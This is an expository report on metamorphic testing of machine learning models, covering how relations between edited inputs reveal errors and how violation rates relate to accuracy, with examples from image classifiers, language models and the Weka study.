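# Metamorphic relations that high-quality machine learning models fail to satisfy

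## Metamorphic relations and the problem of unknown right answers

A metamorphic relation is a rule that links a known change in a system's input to an expected relation between its outputs. For example, shifting a photograph by one pixel should not change the label a classifier gives it, and delaying a seismic recording by two seconds should delay the arrival time a detector reads from it by two seconds. Software testers devised such rules for programs whose correct output is hard to determine. Researchers now apply them to machine learning models, and models with excellent test scores often break them.

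Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave GPT-5.2, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2025, short Python programs from the benchmark CRUXEval, with an input for each, and had it predict the exact output. It was right on 99.24% of them. The researchers then replaced the names in each program with common names sampled at random from 50 popular Python projects, and ran the renamed programs to confirm that the outputs had not changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to about 76%, so renaming turned a right answer into a wrong one for at least 22 programs in every 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 99.24% on the original programs but fell only to 98.37%, so the original scores could not have distinguished the two models.

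Spiess and colleagues queried both models at their default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different answers. This variation cannot explain the 23-point drop, because it would have lowered the first score too.

### The oracle problem

Grading the answers was easy in that experiment, since anyone can run a Python program and check its output. Testers call a way to determine whether an output is correct a "test oracle", and many systems have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, the report that introduced the method, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. A tester can easily confirm that the route exists by checking that each step follows a real link, but confirming that no shorter route exists is hard in any network of realistic size. Chen, Kuo and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Testing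 and Beyond*, add the examples of cryptographic software, which does arithmetic on very large numbers, and compilers, where the tester would have to decide whether two versions of a program in different languages are equivalent.

The same problem is severe in machine learning. People build learned models largely to answer questions that nobody has answered yet, as Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey *Machine Learning Testing*. The usual substitute for an oracle is a set of hand-labelled examples. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains that this is of limited use for language models because their failures can be sparse and depend on phrasing, so real confidence may take millions of test inputs, and because annotators may disagree about what a correct answer looks like. Teams that build a product on a ready-made model often have no labelled data,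 since they never needed any for training.

Testers who don't know the right output can instead check relations between outputs. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (2016), by Segura, Fraser and colleagues, uses the sine function as an example. Few people could tell whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12) without a calculator they trust. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and check whether the results agree. Chen, Kuo and colleagues give an example of a failure in degrees, where the identity becomes sin(180 − x) = sin x. A program returns 0.8415 for 57.3 degrees and 0.8402 for 122.7 degrees. The two values should be equal, so the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing either sine.

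The same authors tested a faulty sine program on five angles whose sines are well known, and it got all five right. They then used ten relations to derive further inputs from those angles, and the program violated between two and seven of the relations for each angle. Some relations held for all five angles, which is a reason to use several. A relation that holds doesn't prove that the outputs are right. For example, a program that returned zero for every angle would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x.

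### Definition

Write f for the function that the system computes, x₁ for the source input (the original) and x₂ for the follow-up input (the changed one). A metamorphic relation has an input part Rᵢ and an output part Rₒ, and it requires that

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If the two inputs satisfy Rᵢ, the two outputs must satisfy Rₒ. For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is equality. A violation is a source and follow-up pair whose outputs do not satisfy Rₒ.

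*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a metamorphic relation over two or more inputs and their outputs, and notes that a tester may need the first output to construct the later inputs. Suppose the route-finding program reports a shortest route of length p from a to c. The tester can then choose a point b on that route and check that the program's shortest distances from a to b and from b to c add up to p.

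Every relation also has a validity domain, meaning the inputs and sizes of change for which it is true of the task. The shortest distance from a to c equals the distance from c to a if every link runs both ways, but it may not if some links are one-way. With images, how the change is made also matters. Shifting a picture cyclically, so that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other, can produce pictures that no camera would take. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, therefore adds a shift that moves content out of view, as a turning camera would. Some relations are strictly necessary and others are only normally expected, so a broken relation may not always be a fault of the model.

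### One test, from source input to verdict

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The relation is that replacing a word with another that keeps the sentiment should not change the label. The tester first picks a source input, such as "The movie is good," from an existing data set or a generator, and checks that it lies in the relation's validity domain. The tester then replaces "good" with "excellent" to make the follow-up input and has the system label both sentences under identical settings. The relation is satisfied if the labels match and violated if they differ, for example if one is "positive" and the other "neutral." Because the tester doesn't need to know the right label, they can write one relation and run it on a million sentences.

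A system with randomness in it may give the same sentence two different labels, so a careful tester also runs the source input twice to measure how much the output varies when the input stays the same. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can vary in this way even when set to always select the most probable next word, because of details of software and hardware.

When a model's outputs are numerical, the tester must decide how large a difference counts as a violation. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts deviations in a model's confidence and in the positions it reports into minor, small, moderate and large, and treats only the moderate and large ones as violations. The thresholds are for experts in the application to set, and a safety-critical system may need stricter ones. For learned models that stand in for physical simulations,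 *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) goes beyond pass and fail, with separate verdicts for skipped tests, inputs outside the relation's domain, differences that come from numerical tolerance, and inconclusive results.

The violation rate over many tests depends heavily on what the tester counts. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model in its original wording and in several paraphrases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the original questions correctly. Its result on the original wording differed from its majority result across the wordings for 3.1% of the questions. For 15.1% of the questions, at least one wording produced a different result from the others. This second figure can rise but not fall as the tester adds paraphrases. Counting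 individual source and follow-up pairs would give yet another rate.

### Invariance, equivariance, sensitivity and direction

The simplest relation is an invariance, which means the output should stay the same when the input changes in a given way. If T is the change, the relation is f(T(x)) = f(x). The paraphrase test has this form, and so does a test of a program that solves systems of linear equations, since the order of the equations doesn't affect the solution. Chen, Cheung and Yiu planted a bug in such a program and gave it three equations in three unknowns, which it solved correctly. When they swapped the second and third equations, it reported no solution. A tester who had only substituted the first answer back into the equations would have missed the bug.

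Under an equivariance, a change to the input should produce a corresponding change in the output. Swapping two columns of coefficients in the same system of equations exchanges two of the unknowns, so the corresponding two numbers in the solution should also swap. Formally, f(T(x)) = S(f(x)), where S is the change in the output that matches the input change T. For the delayed seismic recording, T adds two seconds of delay and S adds two seconds to the arrival time.

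Whether a model's output should be invariant or equivariant to an edit depends on the task. A classifier that names the animal in a photograph should give the same answer when the picture is shifted slightly, while a detector that draws a box around the animal should move the box with the picture.

A sensitivity relation, the opposite of an invariance, requires the output to change, so f(T(x)) ≠ f(x). Terragni mentions systems that report how two people or things in a sentence are related. If the relation is asymmetrical, swapping the names should reverse the result, so when "Anna employs Ben" becomes "Ben employs Anna", the system should report Ben as the employer. Sensitivity relations catch a model that ignores its input and always gives the same answer, which invariances miss because such a model satisfies all of them.

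Often the tester also knows which way the output should move, which makes the relation directional. For a model f that estimates a patient's risk, *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) gives the form f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε, where φ might add ten years to the patient's age and ε is a small tolerance. An unchanged estimate satisfies this relation, and only a fall larger than ε violates it. Similarly, adding a keyword to a search should not increase the number of results. When Segura and colleagues searched Google, they got about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which satisfies the relation.

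### Learning programs and trained models

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, a learning program derives the rules from examples, called training data, and produces a model. In supervised learning, the most widely used kind, each example is labeled with the answer the model should give, such as the name of the animal in a photograph.

A tester can therefore apply a metamorphic relation either to the training data or to the input of a finished model. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, gives a new case the label of the most similar training example, so shuffling the training examples and retraining should not change its predictions except where there are ties. If the predictions do change, the learning program probably has a bug. Spiess and colleagues instead tested a finished model, renaming variables in the input to GPT-5.2 without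 changing the model. A violation in this kind of test may well occur even when the code is flawless, because the fault can lie in what the model learned from its data. This report is mainly about relations on finished models.

Metamorphic testing was applied to finished models late. Identity checks on numerical programs are older than the name, and Segura and colleagues trace them to work on program checking and fault tolerance. Chen, Cheung and Yiu generalised them in 1998 because testers tended to discard the test cases that a program had passed, which could be used to create new ones. Testers began applying the method to machine learning in the late 2000s. *Using JML Runtime Assertion Checking to Automate Metamorphic Testing* (2008), a report from Columbia University, lists machine learning among the applications whose correct output nobody can know in advance. Interest in testing learned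 systems of any kind then rose steeply, and 85% of the papers that Zhang and colleagues counted between 2007 and mid-2019 had appeared since 2016. From about 2018 testers were applying metamorphic relations to deep neural networks, for example by adding rain or fog to road scenes and comparing the steering angles that a driving network produced.

Language models became the main new target of metamorphic testing after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and Zheng and colleagues found that publications multiplied after 2024. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes the broadest early experiment. Terragni recounts that they collected 191 relations from the literature, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since replaced. On average 18% of the tests failed,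 and the failure rate for individual relations reached 80%. These rates overstate the real faults. The researchers inspected 967 of the violations by hand and judged only 62% to be genuine.

### Held-out accuracy and overfitting

Developers normally judge a model by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct answers it gives on data set aside before training. They often set aside a further portion, the validation data, for adjusting the learning program's settings. Testing on held-out data helps developers detect overfitting, in which a model fits features of the training examples that do not carry over to the task. For example, a model that had memorised its training photographs would score 100% on them but do badly on new ones.

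Held-out examples cannot expose a weakness that they share with the training data. Both sets usually come from the same training distribution, which is the range of inputs a source yields and how often it yields each kind. If every photograph of a cow in the collection shows grass, a model can learn to recognise grass, and its held-out accuracy will be excellent because the held-out cows stand on grass too. The score does not reveal this broader kind of overfitting, to a data set or a benchmark as a whole. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that test data usually do not fully represent the data a system will receive after its release.

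A metamorphic test starts from the same held-out examples as an accuracy test but changes them in a way the tester chooses, producing inputs that the original source might rarely or never have supplied. It also compares answers one by one, whereas accuracy is an average. The two measurements can differ widely even when the change is mild. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) studied four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, yet between 8 and 23% of the answers changed.

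## How a model can be accurate and still break a relation

The pathology systems kept their accuracy while up to 23% of their answers changed. Accuracy does limit how often a model can break a relation, though, and the limit is easy to derive. Let e be the share of source inputs on which the model's output is wrong, e′ the share of follow-up inputs on which it is wrong, and V the violation rate, counted over source and follow-up pairs. If the relation is true of the task, the two correct outputs for a pair satisfy it. A model that gets both inputs right therefore satisfies the relation on that pair, and every violation involves at least one wrong output. The share of pairs with at least one wrong output cannot exceed the two error rates added together, so

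V ≤ e + e′.

The argument applies to any kind of relation. Under an invariance, a photograph of a cow and its shifted copy both show a cow, so a classifier that labels them differently is wrong about at least one. Under an equivariance, delaying a recording by two seconds moves the true arrival time from 12 to 14 seconds, so a detector that reports 12 both times is wrong about the delayed recording. Under a sensitivity relation, the employer is Anna in "Anna employs Ben" and Ben in "Ben employs Anna", so a system that names Anna for both is wrong about the second sentence.

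Numerical outputs need a tolerance. If an arrival time counts as correct when it is within 0.1 seconds of the truth, the difference between two correct readings can be off from the expected delay by up to 0.2 seconds, so only a larger discrepancy shows that at least one reading is wrong. Correct outputs can also differ when a task has several right answers. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of a system that must state how David Bowie and "Space Oddity" are related, which could correctly answer "singer" for one input and "author" for the other.

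An ordinary error is a special case of a violation. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) writes each labelled example as an unconditional rule that the output for that input must be that label. If a data set contains only such rules, the violation rate equals the error rate.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of its held-out photographs. A tester makes one edited copy of each, using an edit that should not affect the correct label, and finds that the classifier's prediction changes in 30% of the pairs. In each of those pairs, the classifier must be wrong on at least one photograph, and it is wrong on the original in at most 5% of all pairs. The tester can therefore conclude, without labelling the edited photographs, that the classifier is wrong on at least 25% of them.

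If the edited photographs were distributed like the test set, the classifier would be wrong on about 5% of them too, and V could not exceed 10%. The 20 points above that limit show that the edit produced inputs on which the model is less accurate than its test score suggests. Run-to-run variation can't explain the excess. Two runs on the same unedited photographs would each be wrong 5% of the time, so they could disagree on at most 10%.

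An invariance also puts an upper limit on e′. A wrong follow-up output either differs from the source output, which is a violation, or matches it, which means the source output is wrong too. So e′ ≤ e + V, which is 35% here, and the classifier's accuracy on the edited photographs is between 65% and 75%. The upper and lower limits get closer as the model's error rate on the source inputs falls. GPT-5.2 was wrong on only 0.76% of the original Python programs, so its violation rate under renaming and its error rate on the renamed programs differ by at most 0.76 points.

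This assumes the relation is true. If only 62% of the violations were genuine, as in the large experiment on language models described earlier, the real violation rate would be 18.6% and the error on the edited photographs would be at least 13.6%, still far above 5%.

Comparing accuracy before and after an edit can hide most of the violations, because answers that become wrong and answers that become right cancel out. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored multiple-choice questions by the probability a model assigned to each answer option, first in one wording and then in the best of several. In English, 149 right answers became wrong and 102 wrong answers became right. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, although these figures imply that about one question in ten switched between right and wrong.

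Faghih and colleagues found the same cancellation with GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The model answered 76.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording, and its majority result across the wordings was correct for 75.1%. Their flip rates imply that about 4.4% of the questions changed from correct to not correct and 3.2% changed the other way. In their most extreme case, the small model Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy by both measures, but its result changed on 23% of the questions. They attribute this to offsetting errors, but their flip rates account for only about half of those changes. The other half must be changes between answering wrongly and declining to answer, since they graded those as separate results.

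### The same limit for predicted probabilities

Many models output probabilities, and a version of the inequality holds for these too. Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, tested models that fill in a missing column of a table after reading the other rows. In one example, which uses a table of wines, a model can predict a wine's quality rating with the colour column left out. It can also predict the rating once as if the wine were red and once as if it were white, then average the two predictions, weighted by the probability it gives each colour. By the law of total probability, both methods should give the same distribution. For the wine shown in the paper, the model TabPFNv3 gave two very different distributions.

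They measure the gap Δ between two distributions as the largest difference in the probabilities that the distributions give to any one event. They then prove that

Δ² ≤ K₁ + K₂,

where K₁ is the excess log loss of the direct prediction and K₂ that of the joint prediction of colour and rating. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened, and the excess is the amount above what a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would incur. A gap of 0.2 therefore means that the two excesses add up to at least 0.04, and nobody needs to know the wine's true rating to work this out.

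Every model that Klötergens and colleagues tested broke both this relation and a stricter one, about the order in which a model predicts two columns, on every data set. When the outputs are exact probabilities, any gap above zero counts as a violation, however small, so the size of the gap is more informative. On the ten classification data sets, TabFM had the smallest average gap on five, TabDPT on four and TabPFNv3 on one.

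### What a low violation rate leaves open

The inequality implies that a model with a high violation rate also has a high error rate, but a model can have a high error rate without violating the relation. For example, a model that gives every photograph the same label satisfies every invariance, but it is wrong 90% of the time on a test set with ten equally common animals. A better classifier can still label a cow "horse" both before and after the edit, and that pair counts as agreement. Sensitivity relations can also miss errors. A system that names the employee instead of the employer in both sentences about Anna and Ben is wrong both times, but its answer still changes when it should.

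In practice, some models are consistent and wrong. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 language models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the weakest models give the same answer whatever the wording because they understand little of the question.

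The bottom six models come from several developers and range from 560 million to about 12 billion parameters, yet on each of the six benchmarks their scores are within a point of each other and close to the 25% expected from guessing. The most likely explanation is that each model nearly always picked the same option number.

A violation rate is therefore of little use without an accuracy figure. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) found in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* that more accurate image classifiers are usually more invariant. They also score consistent predictions lower when the model's confidence is low. This discounts consistent guesses, but not a wrong answer that the model gives confidently both times.

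### Average and worst-case rates

V counts pairs, so it is an average over edits. Many studies instead report a worst-case rate, the share of inputs for which at least one of several edits breaks the relation. Suppose each edit has a 1% chance of changing the output, independently of the others. The chance that 15 edits all leave it unchanged is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%, so at least one edit will change the output for about 14% of inputs. A study could correctly report this model's violation rate as 1% using the average or about 14% using the worst case.

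The effects of real edits are not independent, because a model's output changes much more easily on some inputs than on others. If each of 15 edits changed the output on the same 1% of inputs, the worst-case rate would be 1%, and if each changed it on a different 1%, the rate would be 15%. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) reports both kinds of rate for image shifts. For the classifier ResNet-50, 5.5% of random one-pixel shifts changed the output, and the worst-case rate was 13.6% of images.

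Worst-case accuracy can likewise be much lower than average accuracy. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 answered 73.7% of wordings correctly on average, but it answered every wording correctly for only 58.5% of the questions. Its errors still cluster on particular questions. If each wording had an independent 73.7% chance of a correct answer, the model would get every wording right for only about 54% of questions, even with just two wordings per question.

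In the experiment by Lunardi and colleagues, the share of questions that a model always answered the same way fell with each added paraphrase, ending between about 70 and 85%, depending on the benchmark. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order produced nearly the same curves, so the number of paraphrases mattered more than which ones came first. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reported that just a few random rotations and shifts were enough to find failures in the image classifiers of the time.

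This changes what a published rate implies about errors. With k edits per input, the share of inputs with at least one wrong follow-up can be as high as k times e′, so the worst-case rate W satisfies only

W ≤ e + k·e′.

If the 30% for the classifier with 5% error were instead the share of photographs whose label changed under at least one of ten edits, it would require an error rate of only 2.5% on the edited photographs, lower than on the originals. A figure of 30% is therefore strong evidence that the edit makes the model worse if it counts pairs, but may be no evidence of that if it counts inputs over ten edits. To apply the inequality, a reader has to know which of the two a study counted and how many edits it made.

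The choice of measure matters less for ranking models. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, defines its flip rate as the share of questions for which any paraphrase changes the answer. On 500 questions, it also computed the share of all pairs of paraphrases that received different answers. The two rates correlated at 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order.

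Whether the average or the worst-case rate is more useful depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks a question once, in whatever words come to mind, faces the average rate. The worst-case rate matters when someone can try many versions and keep the one that fails, or when a camera sends a system hundreds of slightly different pictures of the same object.

### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

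Because held-out data come from the same source as the training data, the inputs that a model handles badly may be rare in both. In the worked example, if the classifier is wrong on at least 25% of photographs like the edited ones but on only 5% of the whole test set, such photographs can make up at most a fifth of the test set. If they make up 1%, the model could misclassify all of them and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

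Sometimes a model can get the best score only by relying on a feature it shouldn't use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink carries information about the label, and a model that ignores it will score lower on held-out photographs from the same clinics. The ink is still a shortcut, because a model meant to help make the diagnosis will be used on lesions that nobody has marked yet. A tester could expose the shortcut with the invariance that erasing the ink should not change the diagnosis.

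### Underspecification

Shortcuts that raise the score are only part of the explanation. In many tasks, a model that satisfied the relation could score just as well, but training does not favour that model over others. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. If those models behave differently on other inputs, the behaviour the developer gets depends on chance.

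D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the first weeks equally well. But the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% for the first pair and less than 5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart, and the pair the fitting program returned depended on where it started its search.

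Neural networks have millions of unknowns instead of two. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and varied only the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices in training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images the copies scored nearly the same, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary images poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

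Another of their tests was in effect a metamorphic relation. They trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to rate how similar two sentences are, again varying only the seeds. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model that does not associate a profession with either sex should give both comparisons the same rating. All the versions did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But the correlation between a version's bias for each profession and the share of its workers who are women ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

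Comparing violation rates across copies helps to distinguish the two explanations. If a shortcut works on the data, as with the surgical ink, copies that differ only in their seed should all learn it and break the relation about equally often. If the copies have equal accuracy but very different violation rates, the training procedure is underspecified. A developer may then be able to get a model that breaks the relation less often without losing accuracy, for instance by using a metamorphic test to choose among the copies. *Predicting is not Understanding*, a 2022 paper on recognising underspecification, measures it as the volume of the largest set of models that all fit the training and validation data but predict differently elsewhere, divided by the volume of all the models that the procedure could return.

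A larger and more recent experiment found that equally accurate models disagree even on ordinary test data. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 networks on five kinds of medical image, 50 for each combination of image type and design. The networks in each group differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In all but two cases, a statistical test could not distinguish a network's accuracy from that of the best in its group. The share of images whose diagnosis depended on the choice of network ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

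The 50% figure needs some caution because "indistinguishable" is a weak standard when there are few test images. In one of the ultrasound groups, the measured accuracies varied by up to 16%, so some of those networks may have been better than others. Two models should give the same diagnosis for the same image, so at least one is wrong whenever they disagree. The inequality therefore limits disagreement between two of the blood-cell networks, which were about 99% accurate, to at most the sum of their error rates, or about 2% of images.

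Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a small and a large version of one design, using 500 more networks. Where the larger version was clearly more accurate, as with breast ultrasound (89.1% against 84.7%), the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by about 13 percentage points. Agreement barely changed where accuracy stayed the same.

Scale seems to help language models in a similar way. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds give to the next word or word fragment. The models diverged partway through training, and only the larger ones slowly converged again. But scale did not remove the problem when D'Amour and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with 30 copies of a much larger network that had first learned from 300 million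 images. Accuracy on ordinary images was 86.2% and again varied by only 0.1 points, but on images with altered contrast the standard deviation was 1.9 points, more than twice that of the ResNet-50 copies.

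## When a broken relation counts as a fault

The inequality V ≤ e + e′ assumes that the relation is true of the task. Some definitions include this assumption. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (2026), for example, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property, so any violation indicates a fault. In practice, testers also use relations that merely seem reasonable, and violations of those may not indicate a fault.

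*Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes between necessary and expected properties of learning programs. A property is necessary if every correct implementation of the algorithm must have it, so a violation proves a defect. A property is merely expected if users would anticipate it but a correct implementation could lack it. Violating an expected property shows only that the program departs from what its users expect, though that can still matter to someone who relies on the program.

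### The Weka study

Xie and colleagues tested two programs in Weka, a widely used open-source machine learning package. The k-nearest-neighbour program finds the k training examples closest to a new case and predicts their most common label. The naive Bayes program estimates how common each label is and how likely the new case's values are under each label, treating the attributes as independent. It then predicts the most probable label.

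To test each of the researchers' 11 relations, a tester changes the training data, and sometimes the new case as well, and compares the predictions before and after. The predicted label should stay the same unless the tester permutes the labels, in which case it should follow the permutation.

| Change to the data | Nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the values from x to kx + b | necessary | necessary |
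| Permute the labels | necessary only if k = 1 | necessary |
| Reorder the attributes | necessary | necessary |
| Add an attribute unrelated to the label | necessary | necessary |
| Add an attribute that points to the predicted label | necessary only if k = 1 | necessary |
| Add the new case, with its predicted label, to the training data | necessary | expected |
| Duplicate the examples that have the predicted label | necessary | necessary |
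| Duplicate the other examples under new labels | necessary only if k = 1 | necessary |
| Give some of the other examples new labels | necessary | expected |
| Remove another class entirely | necessary only if k = 1 | necessary |
| Remove some examples of other classes | necessary only if k = 1 | expected |

A correct k-nearest-neighbours program can violate the relation that removing a class other than the predicted one leaves the prediction unchanged. Suppose k = 7 and the seven nearest neighbours are three As, two Bs and two Cs, so the program predicts A. If the tester then deletes every C from the training data, the next two neighbours may both be Bs, and the prediction changes to B by four votes to three. Naive Bayes satisfies the relation because it models each class separately. Deleting the Cs raises the estimated shares of A and B by the same factor, so A stays ahead.

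A proven relation is guaranteed only under the conditions its proof assumes. The proof for rescaling assumes that every attribute is multiplied by the same factor, but the relation as worded also allows a tester to rescale only one. Doing so can change which examples are nearest, unless the program first puts all attributes on a common scale.

On randomly generated data, the nearest-neighbour program satisfied all its necessary properties but violated four expected ones, mostly because of ties. In one example with k = 3, the three neighbours have the labels 0, 1 and 2, and the program picks the label that comes first in its list, which is 0. If the tester swaps labels 0 and 2 throughout the data, the prediction should become 2. But the three labels are still tied, so the program picks 0 again. Xie and colleagues do not call this a defect, because the program has to break ties somehow.

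The researchers traced the naive Bayes program's violations of necessary properties to specific parts of its code. The program rounded values to multiples of their average spacing, so in a column containing 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10 it treated each 7 as an 8. It computed some probabilities by subtracting a tiny number from 1, which can give exactly 1 after rounding. It also gave some probability to labels with no training examples, such as 1/14 for an unused label when there were eight examples and six possible labels.

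The last of these is disputable, because adding one to every count is a standard technique, called Laplace smoothing, for avoiding zero probabilities. Weka applies it by default, and its developers could argue that the relation holds only for the textbook version of the algorithm. Xie and colleagues also count picking the first of several tied labels as a defect in naive Bayes, although they accept it in the nearest-neighbour program. A violation proves a defect only relative to a specification, which in this study was the researchers' own reading of each algorithm.

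To measure how many bugs the relations can detect, Xie and colleagues planted small errors in the code, one at a time. This gave 24 usable faulty versions of the nearest-neighbour program and 26 of naive Bayes. The relations detected 19 of the first group and 20 of the second. Seven of the 11 undetected versions behaved exactly like the original program in these tests. Excluding those seven, the detection rate is about 91% for both programs.

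Cross-validation, which measures accuracy on a different held-out part of the data in each of several rounds, missed many of the same bugs. On simulated data with five clearly separated classes, the correct naive Bayes program had an error rate of 0.07%, and so did five of the faulty versions. One faulty nearest-neighbour program overwrote its running sum of squared differences instead of adding to it, so it measured distance on a single attribute. Its error rate was 1.55%, compared with 0.06% for the correct version. A developer who had no correct version to compare it with would probably have been satisfied. But adding an attribute with the same value for every example, which should have no effect, changed the faulty program's prediction in 27% of the pairs.

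### From learning programs to finished models

For a few finished models, a relation follows from the model's formula. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, give an example for the linear support vector machine, a classifier that computes a score D(x) = w·x + b for an input x, where training fixes w and b. Doubling the input adds w·x to the score and tripling it adds the same amount again, so

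D(2x) − D(x) = D(3x) − D(2x).

A discrepancy above the threshold of 10⁻⁶ means there is a bug in the code. This relation and seven others caught 71% of the bugs planted in two image classifiers. But this relation would hold equally well if the model's parameters, w and b, were useless for recognising images.

Most relations on finished models hold because of the task, and no formula guarantees that the model will satisfy them. A photograph and a slightly shifted copy should get the same label, for example, but a neural network may label them differently. A violation shows that an output is wrong without showing why. Dwarakanath and colleagues list four possible causes of a wrong output: deficient training data, a poor network design, a wrong function learned in training, and a bug in the code. They add that a single wrong output does not justify a bug report, because nobody expects a classifier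 to be right every time. The same is true of a single violation. A violation rate far above what the model's test error could explain is stronger evidence of a fault, since it shows that the model is less accurate on the edited inputs.

### The argument from a violation to a fault

For a finished model, the argument has four premises:

1. The relation is true of the task.
2. This particular edit stayed inside the relation's validity domain.
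3. The difference between the outputs is larger than the numerical tolerance.
4. The difference is larger than run-to-run variation.

If the relation is true, the edit is valid and the difference between the two outputs is large enough, at least one of them is wrong. The edit may not have caused the error, however, because a model can also give different answers when the same question is repeated word for word.

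Each premise can be false. Invalid edits caused the most false alarms in the hand-checked sample from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*.

### False relations and excluded inputs

A relation can sound right but be false. For example, adding ten years to a patient's age should not lower the estimated risk of heart disease, but it should lower the estimate for an illness that mainly affects young children.

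Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, used a correct calculator program to show how such failures look to a tester. On 100 random pairs of digits, they tested the relation that adding the same constant to both numbers leaves the result unchanged. Subtraction always satisfied it, and addition never did, because the relation is false for addition. They also tested the relation that multiplying both numbers by a constant greater than 1 increases the result. Addition violated it in 1% of cases, all with two zeros, and multiplication in 11%, all with at least one zero. This relation holds for both operations when the numbers are positive, but zero lies outside its validity domain.

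One method records which inputs produce violations and searches the record for rules. It found that subtraction violates the multiplication relation whenever the first number is smaller than the second. For example, 2 − 5 is −3, and doubling both numbers lowers the result to −6, which the relation does not allow. A tester who reads the rule can see that the relation needs an extra condition.

The rules show where violations occur but not whether they are bugs. Violations at zero could mean that the program mishandles zero or that the relation does not apply there, and the tester still has to decide which. The method also assumes that a relation violated on every input does not apply, so it would miss a program that is always wrong unless the tester notices. Duque-Torres and colleagues tried it only on this one fault-free calculator, so their experiment cannot show how well it separates bugs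 from misapplied relations.

### Edits that change the right answer

A digit classifier should give the same label when a tester rotates a handwritten 6 by a few degrees. If the tester rotates it by 180 degrees, the 6 becomes a 9, and the label should change. A 0 or an 8 should keep its label after the same rotation, so whether the relation is valid depends on the digit as well as the angle.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often automatic tools make this kind of mistake. They ran five tools that alter or generate pictures until a classifier gives an unexpected label. In the digit experiments, every picture was supposed to show a 5. They asked 220 people what the pictures showed, with two people judging each one. They counted a picture as valid if people could confidently give it a label from the task, even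 if it wasn't the original one.

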